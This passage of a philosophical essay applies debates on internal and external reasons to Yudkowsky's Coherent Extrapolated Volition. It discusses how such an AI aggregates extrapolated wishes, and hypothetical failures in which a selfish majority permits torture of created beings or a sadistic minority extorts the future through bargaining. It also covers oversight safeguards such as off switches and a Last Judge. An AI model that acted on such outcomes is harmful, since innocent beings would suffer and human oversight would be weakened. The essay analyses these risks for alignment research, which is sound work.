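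An internalist could reply that Archie has no reason to stay away, because he could not act for that reason. Robertson does not find this reply entirely adequate, and it does little more than repeat the principle that Millgram is attacking. Robertson's observation that Archie may have two separate reasons to stay away is more useful. Going would be bad for the mourners and also for Archie, whose life gets worse each time he upsets someone.

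The reason that concerns Archie's own life looks internal. He wants things to go better, and he would stay at home if he knew what was going wrong. He could probably know this without becoming sensitive. A tone-deaf man can learn that his singing is painful by seeing people wince and having his sister tell him why. He can then decline to sing at a wedding without ever hearing what is wrong with his voice. Archie might likewise take his sister's word that he should keep away from funerals. Williams allowed that people sometimes act on the word of an authority they trust without knowing the reason, though he regarded such cases as secondary.

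If Archie cares at all about the mourners, his sister's advice can lead him to the other reason too. If he doesn't, he is in the same position as the cruel husband, and his insensitivity adds nothing to the externalist's case. Nate's case is harder to explain away, because any hint would spoil his party.

Lillehammer points out that Millgram's example does not work against versions of internalism that base Archie's reasons on what an improved Archie would advise him to do. The improved Archie can see the reason, although he no longer has it himself. Extrapolation also has to distinguish what the improved Archie would want for himself from what he would want the actual Archie to do. With the understanding he now lacks, Archie would want to go to the funeral and comfort people. An AI that acted on that desire would send the actual Archie there, where he would do harm. The improved Archie would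 want him to stay at home and perhaps write a letter.

An extrapolation used this way can find a reason that Archie could not reach by himself. But it first has to give him a new capacity, which a real person like him might get only through something like therapy. Lillehammer concludes that internalists who rely on the improved adviser lose any interesting connection between people's reasons and their present desires. That seems too strong for Archie, because his wish for a better life still explains why the advice is good for him. The conclusion is more convincing for the husband, whose improved self would have to get his concern for his wife from somewhere other than his present desires.

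### Seeing a reason after a conversion

John McDowell, who defended external reasons in *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), thinks that people who were badly brought up can also fail to see their reasons. Cadilha (2019), in *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons*, illustrates the view with a wallet that a passer-by has dropped. Suppose that the man who finds it grew up among thieves. He knows whose wallet it is and sees no reason to give it back. According to McDowell, there is a reason, and the man would see it if he had been properly brought up.

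Williams assumed that if the thief could come to see such a reason by considering the matter correctly, correct deliberation would have to lead him to it. McDowell rejects this. The thief might first have to become someone who can consider the matter correctly, and he need not become one by reasoning. It might take something like a conversion. McDowell calls the change "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly" (quoted in Cadilha). So the thief can have had the reason all along, although no argument would have brought him to see it. The philosopher Axel Honneth compares him to someone closed to modern music, who can't be argued into enjoying twelve-tone compositions.

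On Williams's condition, the thief has no reason to return the wallet if only a conversion would make him want to. But Williams saw no fixed boundary between reasoning and conversion, so he could count some changes of heart as deliberation. For example, the thief might meet a woman who had lost a month's wages, imagine being in her place, and find that he cared about her loss. McDowell makes the stronger claim that the thief has a reason to return the wallet even if nothing in him could respond to her story.

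McDowell shows a gap in Williams's argument, which moves too quickly from considering something correctly to having reached that state by correct reasoning. But it is much less clear how anyone could tell a conversion that reveals reasons from one that only produces new beliefs. Recruits to a violent sect also say that their eyes have been opened, and the Wingraves could tell Owen that he would see the point of military honour if he had been a better son.

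Cadilha objects that if only people with the right upbringing can see the reasons, and the right upbringing is the one that lets people see them, neither can be checked independently. McDowell accepts this, and says that "we have only our own lights to go on". People can still criticize their moral beliefs one at a time while relying on the rest. But the thief got his moral beliefs from thieves, and whether he has better ones seems to be a matter of luck.

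Wang defends McDowell by comparing conversion to a change in how a picture looks. A drawing that someone has always seen as a duck can suddenly look like a rabbit. The viewer does not reason from the duck to the rabbit, but the change is not mysterious. Wang adds that people can be justified in believing what they see without being able to argue for it, as when someone sees a red triangle and believes that it is there.

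The comparison shows that people can change their view of a situation without deliberating. It is weaker evidence that they have discovered anything, since the drawing is no more a rabbit than a duck. A trainee doctor who learns to see a tumour on an X-ray would be a better comparison for McDowell, because the tumour is really there even when she sees only grey patches. But a surgeon can operate and find out whether she was right, and there is no comparable way to find out whether the thief was.

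An extrapolation of the thief might well include the reason McDowell has in mind. Yudkowsky's procedure lets people grow up farther together, so it can give the thief something like a second upbringing. After twenty imaginary years among honest people, he may want to return the wallet, and the AI does not need an argument that would have persuaded him at the start. But the AI would equally follow whatever he came to want if he spent those years among more skilled thieves.

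### Whom the examples persuade

Lillehammer complains that many externalists rely entirely on examples like these. Someone who does not already share their intuitions has no reason to change his mind. An internalist can hear the whole story of the husband, agree that he is a brute, and sincerely see no further fact about his reasons.

The complaint does not apply equally to all five people. Nearly everyone agrees that Parfit's man has a reason to avoid agony, including Sobel, who defends the theories Parfit attacks. A theory that implies otherwise has a serious problem, even if a few people accept the implication. People disagree much more about the husband. Millgram and McDowell go beyond intuition by each explaining how a person could have a reason that he cannot reach by reasoning. But their explanations show only that this is possible. We still have to rely on a judgment about the example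 to believe that Archie or the thief actually has such a reason.

The agony example therefore counts most heavily against Williams, but it doesn't establish much of what externalists want. It suggests that people's reasons can depend on what they will care about as well as on what they care about now. The husband may never care about his wife. If he never does but still has a reason to be kind to her, that reason must come from something other than his own concerns, and the agony example doesn't support reasons of that kind.

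### Whether extrapolation would find such reasons

Suppose, though, that externalists are right about the husband. Would an extrapolation discover his reason?

Yudkowsky considered something like this in the 2004 essay, when he discussed people who think their own morality should be the law. He wrote that if there is a "chain of moral logic" so obvious that nobody who listened fairly could reject it, the extrapolation would produce it. He did not expect this to happen, but he allowed for it in his planning.

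Williams would count a reason reached by such a chain as internal, just as he counted Kant's view of morality. If the chain moved every human being who listened with an open mind, there would be a sound deliberative route to its conclusion from each person's S. The passage therefore covers moral truths that anyone could be argued into accepting. The externalist is talking about a husband who could hear every argument with an open mind and not change.

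But Yudkowsky did not rely on argument alone. He wanted the extrapolation to run far enough for people to look back in horror at something they now consider normal, as people today look back at slavery. He suggested that this might be, for example, keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. People turned against slavery partly because of arguments, and partly because they read what former slaves had written about their lives or grew up among others who already hated it. An extrapolation could include all these influences. Anyone who agrees with McDowell that moral insight can come from upbringing should see this as an advantage over a procedure that allowed only deliberation.

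An extrapolation follows influences whether or not they improve people. Yudkowsky hoped it would seek out the light in human nature, but added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

A failure to find an external reason would also be hard to notice. Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that human moral judgment depends on something no machine can imitate. He thought that the AI would then find that it could not predict people's judgments, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly. But in the husband's case, the AI correctly predicts that he will not care about his wife after fifty years of thought, so no test of its accuracy would reveal that he has a reason to care.

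### Whether "knew more" includes knowing one's reasons

A simple proposal for closing the gap is to include the husband's reason to be kind in the knowledge that extrapolation gives him. If he has such a reason, he is ignorant of it, and extrapolation replaces ignorance with knowledge, just as it gives Fred the diamond's location.

This would probably change what he wants. Williams granted that people who believe they have a reason to do something are at least somewhat motivated to do it. If the AI gave its model of the husband the belief that his wife's pain is a reason to stop, the modelled husband would be somewhat inclined to stop, and his extrapolated volition might favour her.

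But to tell him his reasons, the AI must already know what they are. It can find the diamond by looking in the boxes, but to find out whether the wife's pain is a reason for a man who doesn't care about it, it needs a standard for what counts as a reason, and someone must supply that standard. Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to supply it. He complains that people who propose to give an AI four great moral principles never ask what will happen if the principles are wrong. The AI could instead consult people's extrapolated judgment about reasons, but it needs the standard to do the extrapolation. Or it might try to work out the truth about reasons by itself, but then its makers would have to decide which methods of moral inquiry it should trust.

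Even if the AI had a reliable standard, it would be putting the reason into its model of the husband and then reading it out as something he wanted, rather than discovering it by extrapolation. The want would not come from his S by any route that Williams would recognize. A designer who was confident of the standard could skip the husband's imaginary change of heart and tell the AI directly to protect the wife.

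Suppose instead that "knew more" covers only ordinary facts, such as what he said to her last night and how long she lay awake. The AI can then discover these facts without a theory of reasons, and Williams could accept every belief it adds. The facts would move many cruel people, but some might not be moved, and the AI would then miss any external reasons they had.

A possible middle way is for the AI to give the husband a full understanding of what his wife's fear is like for her. This seems like ordinary factual knowledge, but McDowell would say that nobody fully understands her fear without seeing it as a reason to stop. On his account, kind and cruel people differ in how they see a situation, so the kind person needs no extra desire. If he is right, a husband who fully understood would not remain cruel, and the AI would only need to give him enough ordinary knowledge.

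Cadilha finds this implausible because it implies that two people could never understand a situation in exactly the same way and yet see different reasons to act. The husband might understand his wife's fear perfectly well and even use that understanding to frighten her, just as torturers often know a good deal about the pain they inflict.

McDowell's view would not help the AI's makers much even if it were true. They would need to know whether they had given the husband the whole truth about his wife's fear. If he was still indifferent, McDowell would say that he had not yet grasped something. The makers could know this only if they already knew that her fear was a reason for him, so they would again need the standard they had hoped to do without.

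An AI could also compare many extrapolations of the same person. Suppose it gives the thief a hundred imaginary upbringings. In ninety of them he comes to think that he should return wallets, and he still thinks so after spending time with people who disagree. In the other ten he becomes a contented thief, but usually changes his mind when he meets honest people. This would be some evidence that the honest versions had learned something, since knowledge tends to survive comparison with the alternatives better than habit does. The evidence would not be conclusive, because honesty might last by making people easier to live with, and this would explain the pattern whether or not the thief had an external reason. The result also depends on which upbringings the AI tries.

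Internalists don't have to choose between these ways of reading "knew more", because they think there are no external reasons for the extrapolation to miss. On their view, if nothing the husband could learn or imagine would lead him to care about his wife, the AI makes no mistake about his reasons when it reports that he wouldn't want to treat her better. An externalist can accept that report as a correct prediction of what he would want, but not as evidence that he has no reason to treat her better.

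## Extrapolating a population in which some people lack the motive

The cruel husband's extrapolated volition may include no concern for his wife, but an AI built on CEV would extrapolate the volitions of everyone alive and act where they agree. Most people would presumably want him to stop. How much his missing motive matters therefore depends on how CEV combines people's wishes and on how many other people are like him.

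### How the wishes combine

Under Yudkowsky's rules, agreement on a wish grows as more people actively support it and shrinks as more people actively oppose it. Supporters count for more if they feel strongly or have a settled philosophy, and opponents count for less if they are muddled. A minor, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent.

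The essay gives no formula, but invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose a group's weight is its share of the population, times the strength of its wish from 0 to 10, times the wish's clarity from 0 to 1. If the 60 per cent have a strength of 2 and a clarity of 0.5, their weight is 0.6. If the 10 per cent have a strength of 8 and a clarity of 1, their weight is 0.8, so they outweigh the larger group.

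The AI also needs less agreement to block an outcome than to steer people into one. Moderate agreement might be enough to stop husbands from beating their wives, whereas imposing one kind of marriage on everyone would require overwhelming agreement.

Yudkowsky demoted these rules within two days of writing them. He had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a pleasant world to live in. CEV was supposed to be the procedure, which runs first and may then write its own replacement. If it started out by requiring compromise, people would have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement, and the programmers' first choices might last for ever. He therefore wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and kept the rules only as a possible part of it, if they did not get in the way. As a result, the rule that lets 10 per cent block 60 per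 cent might not be in force when a minority needs it.

Yudkowsky's later account protects minorities differently, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence and can use most of it on the decisions it cares about most. Yudkowsky expects that a small group of animal-rights activists could protect animals this way, because few other people would gain much from hurting them.

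He also expects extrapolation to bring people closer together. Hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side in a feud hates the other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up. The online post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues instead that agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate. A Marxist and a fundamentalist Christian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each could redesign the universe, each one's paradise would be hell for the other. The post suggests first finding what people agree on and then extrapolating that.

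One commenter replied that the AI would model the fundamentalist as expecting the same things to happen as the AI does, rather than just telling him that God does not exist and recording his protests. His grand ideals, on this account, would matter only where they affected situations he might actually live through. This may settle many quarrels that rest on different expectations, but it does not resolve the husband's case, because he already knows what will happen when he goes home.

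### Other people's motives

Suppose the AI stops the husband from frightening his wife. No sound deliberation from his S would lead him to want this, and his extrapolated self does not favour it either. The AI is acting on other people's motives when it restrains him.

An internalist can accept this. A policeman can restrain a bank robber without supposing that the robber has a reason to be restrained, and CEV, which claims no moral authority, does not imply that the husband has such a reason. But even if every individual extrapolation consisted only of sound deliberation, the combined result could be one that a particular person would never reach. It would be misleading to call that result internalist without saying whose motives it came from.

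Externalists may find the arrangement reassuring. If the husband does have an external reason to be kind to his wife, the AI can make him treat her kindly without detecting that reason, because other people care about her. His lack of the motive then does little practical harm, but the harm would be much greater if most people lacked it.

One could avoid binding people in this way by giving each person what their own extrapolated volition favours. Yudkowsky thinks humanity might end up choosing such a system but should not start with one. A collective procedure can decide to hand decisions over to individuals, but if individuals controlled only their own affairs from the start, nobody could revise the rules about which affairs belonged to whom, and any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

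### Infants

Infants are Yudkowsky's main example of what could go wrong with an individual system. A six-month-old does not want to become an adult. According to him, the idea that infants are destined to grow up exists only in their genes and their parents, not in their own minds at that age. If an AI gave such a mind more knowledge and faster thought, the result might be a kind of super-infant, enormously capable but without ordinary human concerns. He also worries about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what the rest of us would call rescue.

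He suspects that the other 95 per cent would, under extrapolation, want infants to grow up first, perhaps by requiring a six-year-old to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. But he is not sure, because a civilization of the thirty-second century might be used to far stranger minds and see nothing wrong with super-infants. He therefore wants humanity to decide this, rather than the programmers.

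Williams's condition probably gives an infant no reason to grow up. An infant wants food, warmth and its mother, and no deliberation leads from these desires to wanting an education, if infants deliberate at all. Parents do not usually worry about this, because they have their own reasons for bringing up a child.

Extrapolated volition, however, is meant to help the person extrapolated, and it starts from that person's present mind, which is a poor starting point for an infant. CEV avoids the problem only because so many adults care what becomes of infants. The later account includes very young children among the people to be extrapolated, on the ground that ignoring powerless people is what a jerk would do. The super-infants would therefore get a say, though the adults would greatly outnumber them.

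### If only one person in five cares

In another of the essay's cases, only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind under extrapolation, and the other 80 per cent are selfish. The selfish majority would not vote to harm themselves, but they might adopt a rule that people can do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the people voting for it, and its victims do not exist yet and have no vote. The majority might also vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from the next round, or to make sure that they grew up selfish as well. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

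Strong objections from a minority might block the torture rule, as in the example of 10 per cent against 60. In Yudkowsky's later version of the case, they would not, because 90 per cent of people are selfish and would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that they outweigh even passionate opponents.

If externalists are right, these people have a reason not to permit torture, just as the husband has a reason to be kind. But now the people who have the motive are too few to outweigh those who lack it. The AI could extrapolate everyone perfectly and conclude that humanity wants to allow torture.

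Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls the majority rotten must be comparing them with something better, and that the idea of something better has to come from a human mind. People who worry about CEV tend to imagine a horrible outcome and recoil from it, but he points out that CEV extrapolates the part of them that recoils, not the part that imagined the outcome. He responds similarly to a proposal to extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Whoever proposes this has already judged that compassion is better, and the AI would extrapolate that judgment anyway.

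This is a good answer to people who find the outcome horrible but forget that others do too. It helps less here, because by hypothesis only a fifth of humanity finds it horrible. An externalist can also agree that every judgment about torture comes from somebody's brain. Judgments about prime numbers do too, and few people think a vote could change which numbers are prime.

Yudkowsky does not claim to have ruled the case out. He thinks a special rule against it would make the procedure more complicated and error-prone, and might forbid something that made more sense than the programmers realized. He adds that the programmers would be ashamed to have meddled if humanity would have turned out kind without their help.

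### Rights that hold whatever anyone thinks

Christian Rovner, whose questions appear at the end of the essay, was uncomfortable that CEV left such outcomes open. Yudkowsky suggested this was because Rovner's morality holds that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, while CEV puts them to a vote. But an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, because the right isn't recorded anywhere else. If most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share that belief, the majority may win.

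He then asked whether Rovner would want a small minority to impose its idea of an inalienable right on people who did not share it. Rovner wanted people to have that power only over themselves, which is the individual system again. Yudkowsky thought that writing a bill of rights into the AI would amount to taking over the world, and he would not want al-Qaeda programmers to write in theirs. He thought that if he set down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would produce a bill of rights itself, and that most people would then say those rights should never have depended on a vote.

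Rovner does not need external reasons to hold that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If "right" refers to a standard extrapolated from the speaker's present mind, Rovner can truly say this, just as Martin can truly say that killing would be wrong even after he had taken the pill. Rovner needs external reasons only to add that the 80 per cent, who would never come to care, still have a reason to respect their victims' rights.

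The objection about taking over the world also counts against leaving torture to a vote, because that imposes the majority's choice on beings who have no vote. Yudkowsky later recognized this and asked what had become of fairness to the artificial people whom the majority would hurt.

### Off switches and second tries

Yudkowsky's safeguards let the programmers refuse an outcome without choosing one: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Until they set the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers can shut it down, vote on whether to do so, or leave the decision to the Last Judge, who can only approve or reject the predicted outcome. In the later account, the judge would sit in a room full of explosives that would go off if the answer were no, so that the programmers would learn only the answer.

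The judge would have a hard job, because stopping everything shocking might also stop moral progress. Yudkowsky is certain that something about even a very good future would horrify us, just as America in 2000 would have horrified people in 1800. Many abolitionists would have been pleased to see the end of slavery but disgusted by interracial marriage.

If the judge says no, the programmers may try again with a different starting population. They might extrapolate an idealized generic human, perhaps with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of people in the top 1 per cent for niceness. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. He would consider it gerrymandering to go through many populations looking for an answer they liked.

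These measures do bring in standards that did not come from extrapolating humanity. The judge decides by his or her own present values, which are human motives but have not been extrapolated. Since the judge can only say no, this is a fairly modest addition.

Changing the population gives the programmers much more influence. They have to decide to push the generic human towards altruism rather than, say, piety, and to measure niceness. Yudkowsky calculates that three tries give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the information needed to pick one of three options. But most of their influence would come from choosing the options. Extrapolating invented people also breaks the connection with Williams, because the process doesn't start from any actual person's S.

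In the later account, Yudkowsky replaces the judge with a vote. The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the project's contributors, who can only accept or reject the first result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote again, and if they reject the second result too, the AI shuts down.

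He defends leaving out the selfish parts as a kind of poetic justice, since people who think it is all right to disregard others have no grounds to complain when others disregard them. This argument appeals to the selfish person's own principles, as an internalist would want. It won't persuade someone who never claimed to be treated unfairly and simply wanted to win, but the contributors don't need to persuade him. They are acting on their own motives, and can refuse to run a machine they would regret building even if he has no reason to agree.

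### People who want others harmed

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argues that the parliamentary model would give enormous power to a small group who want others to suffer, unlike the selfish majority, who merely do not mind it.

When parties bargain, what they will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original proposal, each party then has a chance of becoming dictator. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a population in which 1 per cent would like to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1 to an ordinary person, hell −100, and a future with nothing in it 0. Suppose, generously, that any of the other 99 per cent would give everyone heaven. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

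0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse for ordinary people than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand the entire future in return for not doing harm. If they were 2 per cent of the population, the figure would be −1.02, and everyone else would be better off agreeing to a future of moderate suffering.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

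Cederborg's remedy is to give each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to that person. A commenter suggested two other protections: letting people have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other people's minds, and forbidding any outcome that includes someone who does not consent to be there. Cederborg replied that these would not help against fanatics who want all heretics punished and regard this as central to their morality. They can want this without knowing any heretic's name. A later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that the underlying fault affects any AI meant to serve a group as a whole.

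The remedy does not require external reasons, because the heretics' desire not to be tortured is enough to explain why they would insist on it. But the designers would have to build in the principle that people's wishes about themselves deserve special weight, since the fanatics' extrapolated volitions would reject it. The remedy also protects only people whose wishes the AI already counts, so it does nothing for the beings that the selfish majority might create.

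### Limits on what extrapolated wishes can do

*Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes minimum standards for AI, says designers should fix some limits in advance. The AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may not trade these constraints against competence, and it should refuse if it cannot satisfy them. Even humanity's extrapolated volition cannot override them. For example, patients may stick to a treatment better if someone exaggerates its chances of success. If idealized people approved of such kind lies, an AI following CEV would exaggerate, but one with fixed constraints would not.

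The paper defends its constraints as "an objectivity of means, not of ends", because almost any set of goals is more likely to be achieved with accuracy, honesty and predictable rules. It compares the constraints to John Rawls's primary goods, things such as liberty and income that people want whatever else they want. An internalist can accept this defence, since nearly everyone has some motive to want the means to their own ends.

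But in the case of the kind lie, honesty does not serve the patient's ends. A strict rule of honesty plausibly works better overall, because an AI that lied whenever it seemed helpful would soon lose everybody's trust. Well-informed people would presumably see this too, and their extrapolated volitions would then favour the rule. If the designers would keep the rule even when everyone had understood this argument and still preferred the lie, they are treating honesty as an end. Even this does not require an external reason, because they may simply care about honesty.

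The constraints would not stop the selfish 80 per cent either, because torturers benefit from accurate information and predictable rules as much as anyone does. The paper uses "lawfulness" to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone alike, and a rule allowing people to torture the beings they create could meet that test. The paper says that AI systems should keep their other safeguards against harmful but lawful requests, but those safeguards need a separate justification.

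*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating preferences as basic. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and sometimes the values cannot be compared on a single scale. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and living securely in a country without political freedom may find that neither option is better. Asking what people would prefer with more information solves only part of the problem. Preferences can also drift, or change because people adopt a new way of life or adapt to oppression, and the later preferences need not be better informed.

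Tan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put CEV into practice. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant would respect its user's values, but might refuse to harm someone else for him. The wife's protection would then come from an agreement about assistants and would not depend on what her husband valued.

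Most of what Tan and colleagues call reasons would belong to Williams's S. They mention desires, judgments (for example, that a film is artistic enough to be worth watching) and intentions, such as pursuing a particular career. External reasons might enter when people negotiate. Suppose most people would like an AI to copy published stories, and the copyright holders want a veto. Tan and colleagues say that one could justify the veto as a policy everyone would prefer once they understood its drawbacks and benefits. That justification requires only internal reasons. One could also justify the veto with Scanlon's contractualism, because mutual respect requires people to take the holders' claims seriously. Scanlon thought the wife's pain was a reason for her husband whatever he cared about, so he would probably say that this requirement gives even an indifferent majority a reason to respect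 the veto.

*Position* objects that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. Tan and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that priority go to those whom a decision would harm most, or even that all the weight go to whoever objects most strongly. That could protect the wife, but beings who do not exist yet would need somebody to negotiate for them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject CEV altogether in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They take it to imply that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. This is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who allowed that humanity might not want anything coherent. They also say that the al-Qaeda programmers and the atheist in his example discover that they agree on a single extrapolated volition.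 But the two sides agree only on a procedure, which the programmers still hope will lead everyone to Islam.

Leibo and colleagues themselves think societies hold together without needing a hidden common goal, through laws, courts and informal norms, which people enforce by showing approval and disapproval. In their view, an AI should learn what is appropriate in each setting, and people who lose a dispute about how it behaves should still have a place in society.

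This can work on the husband without external reasons. If his neighbours despise men who frighten their wives, and he wants their respect, he has an internal reason to stop, but he has no such reason if they think his behaviour normal. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and they do not claim that any objective standard connects what is appropriate with what is good. They can still condemn slavery by the standards they hold now. But some slaveholders might not have been moved by any argument, however good. Saying that even they had a reason to free their slaves would require external reasons.
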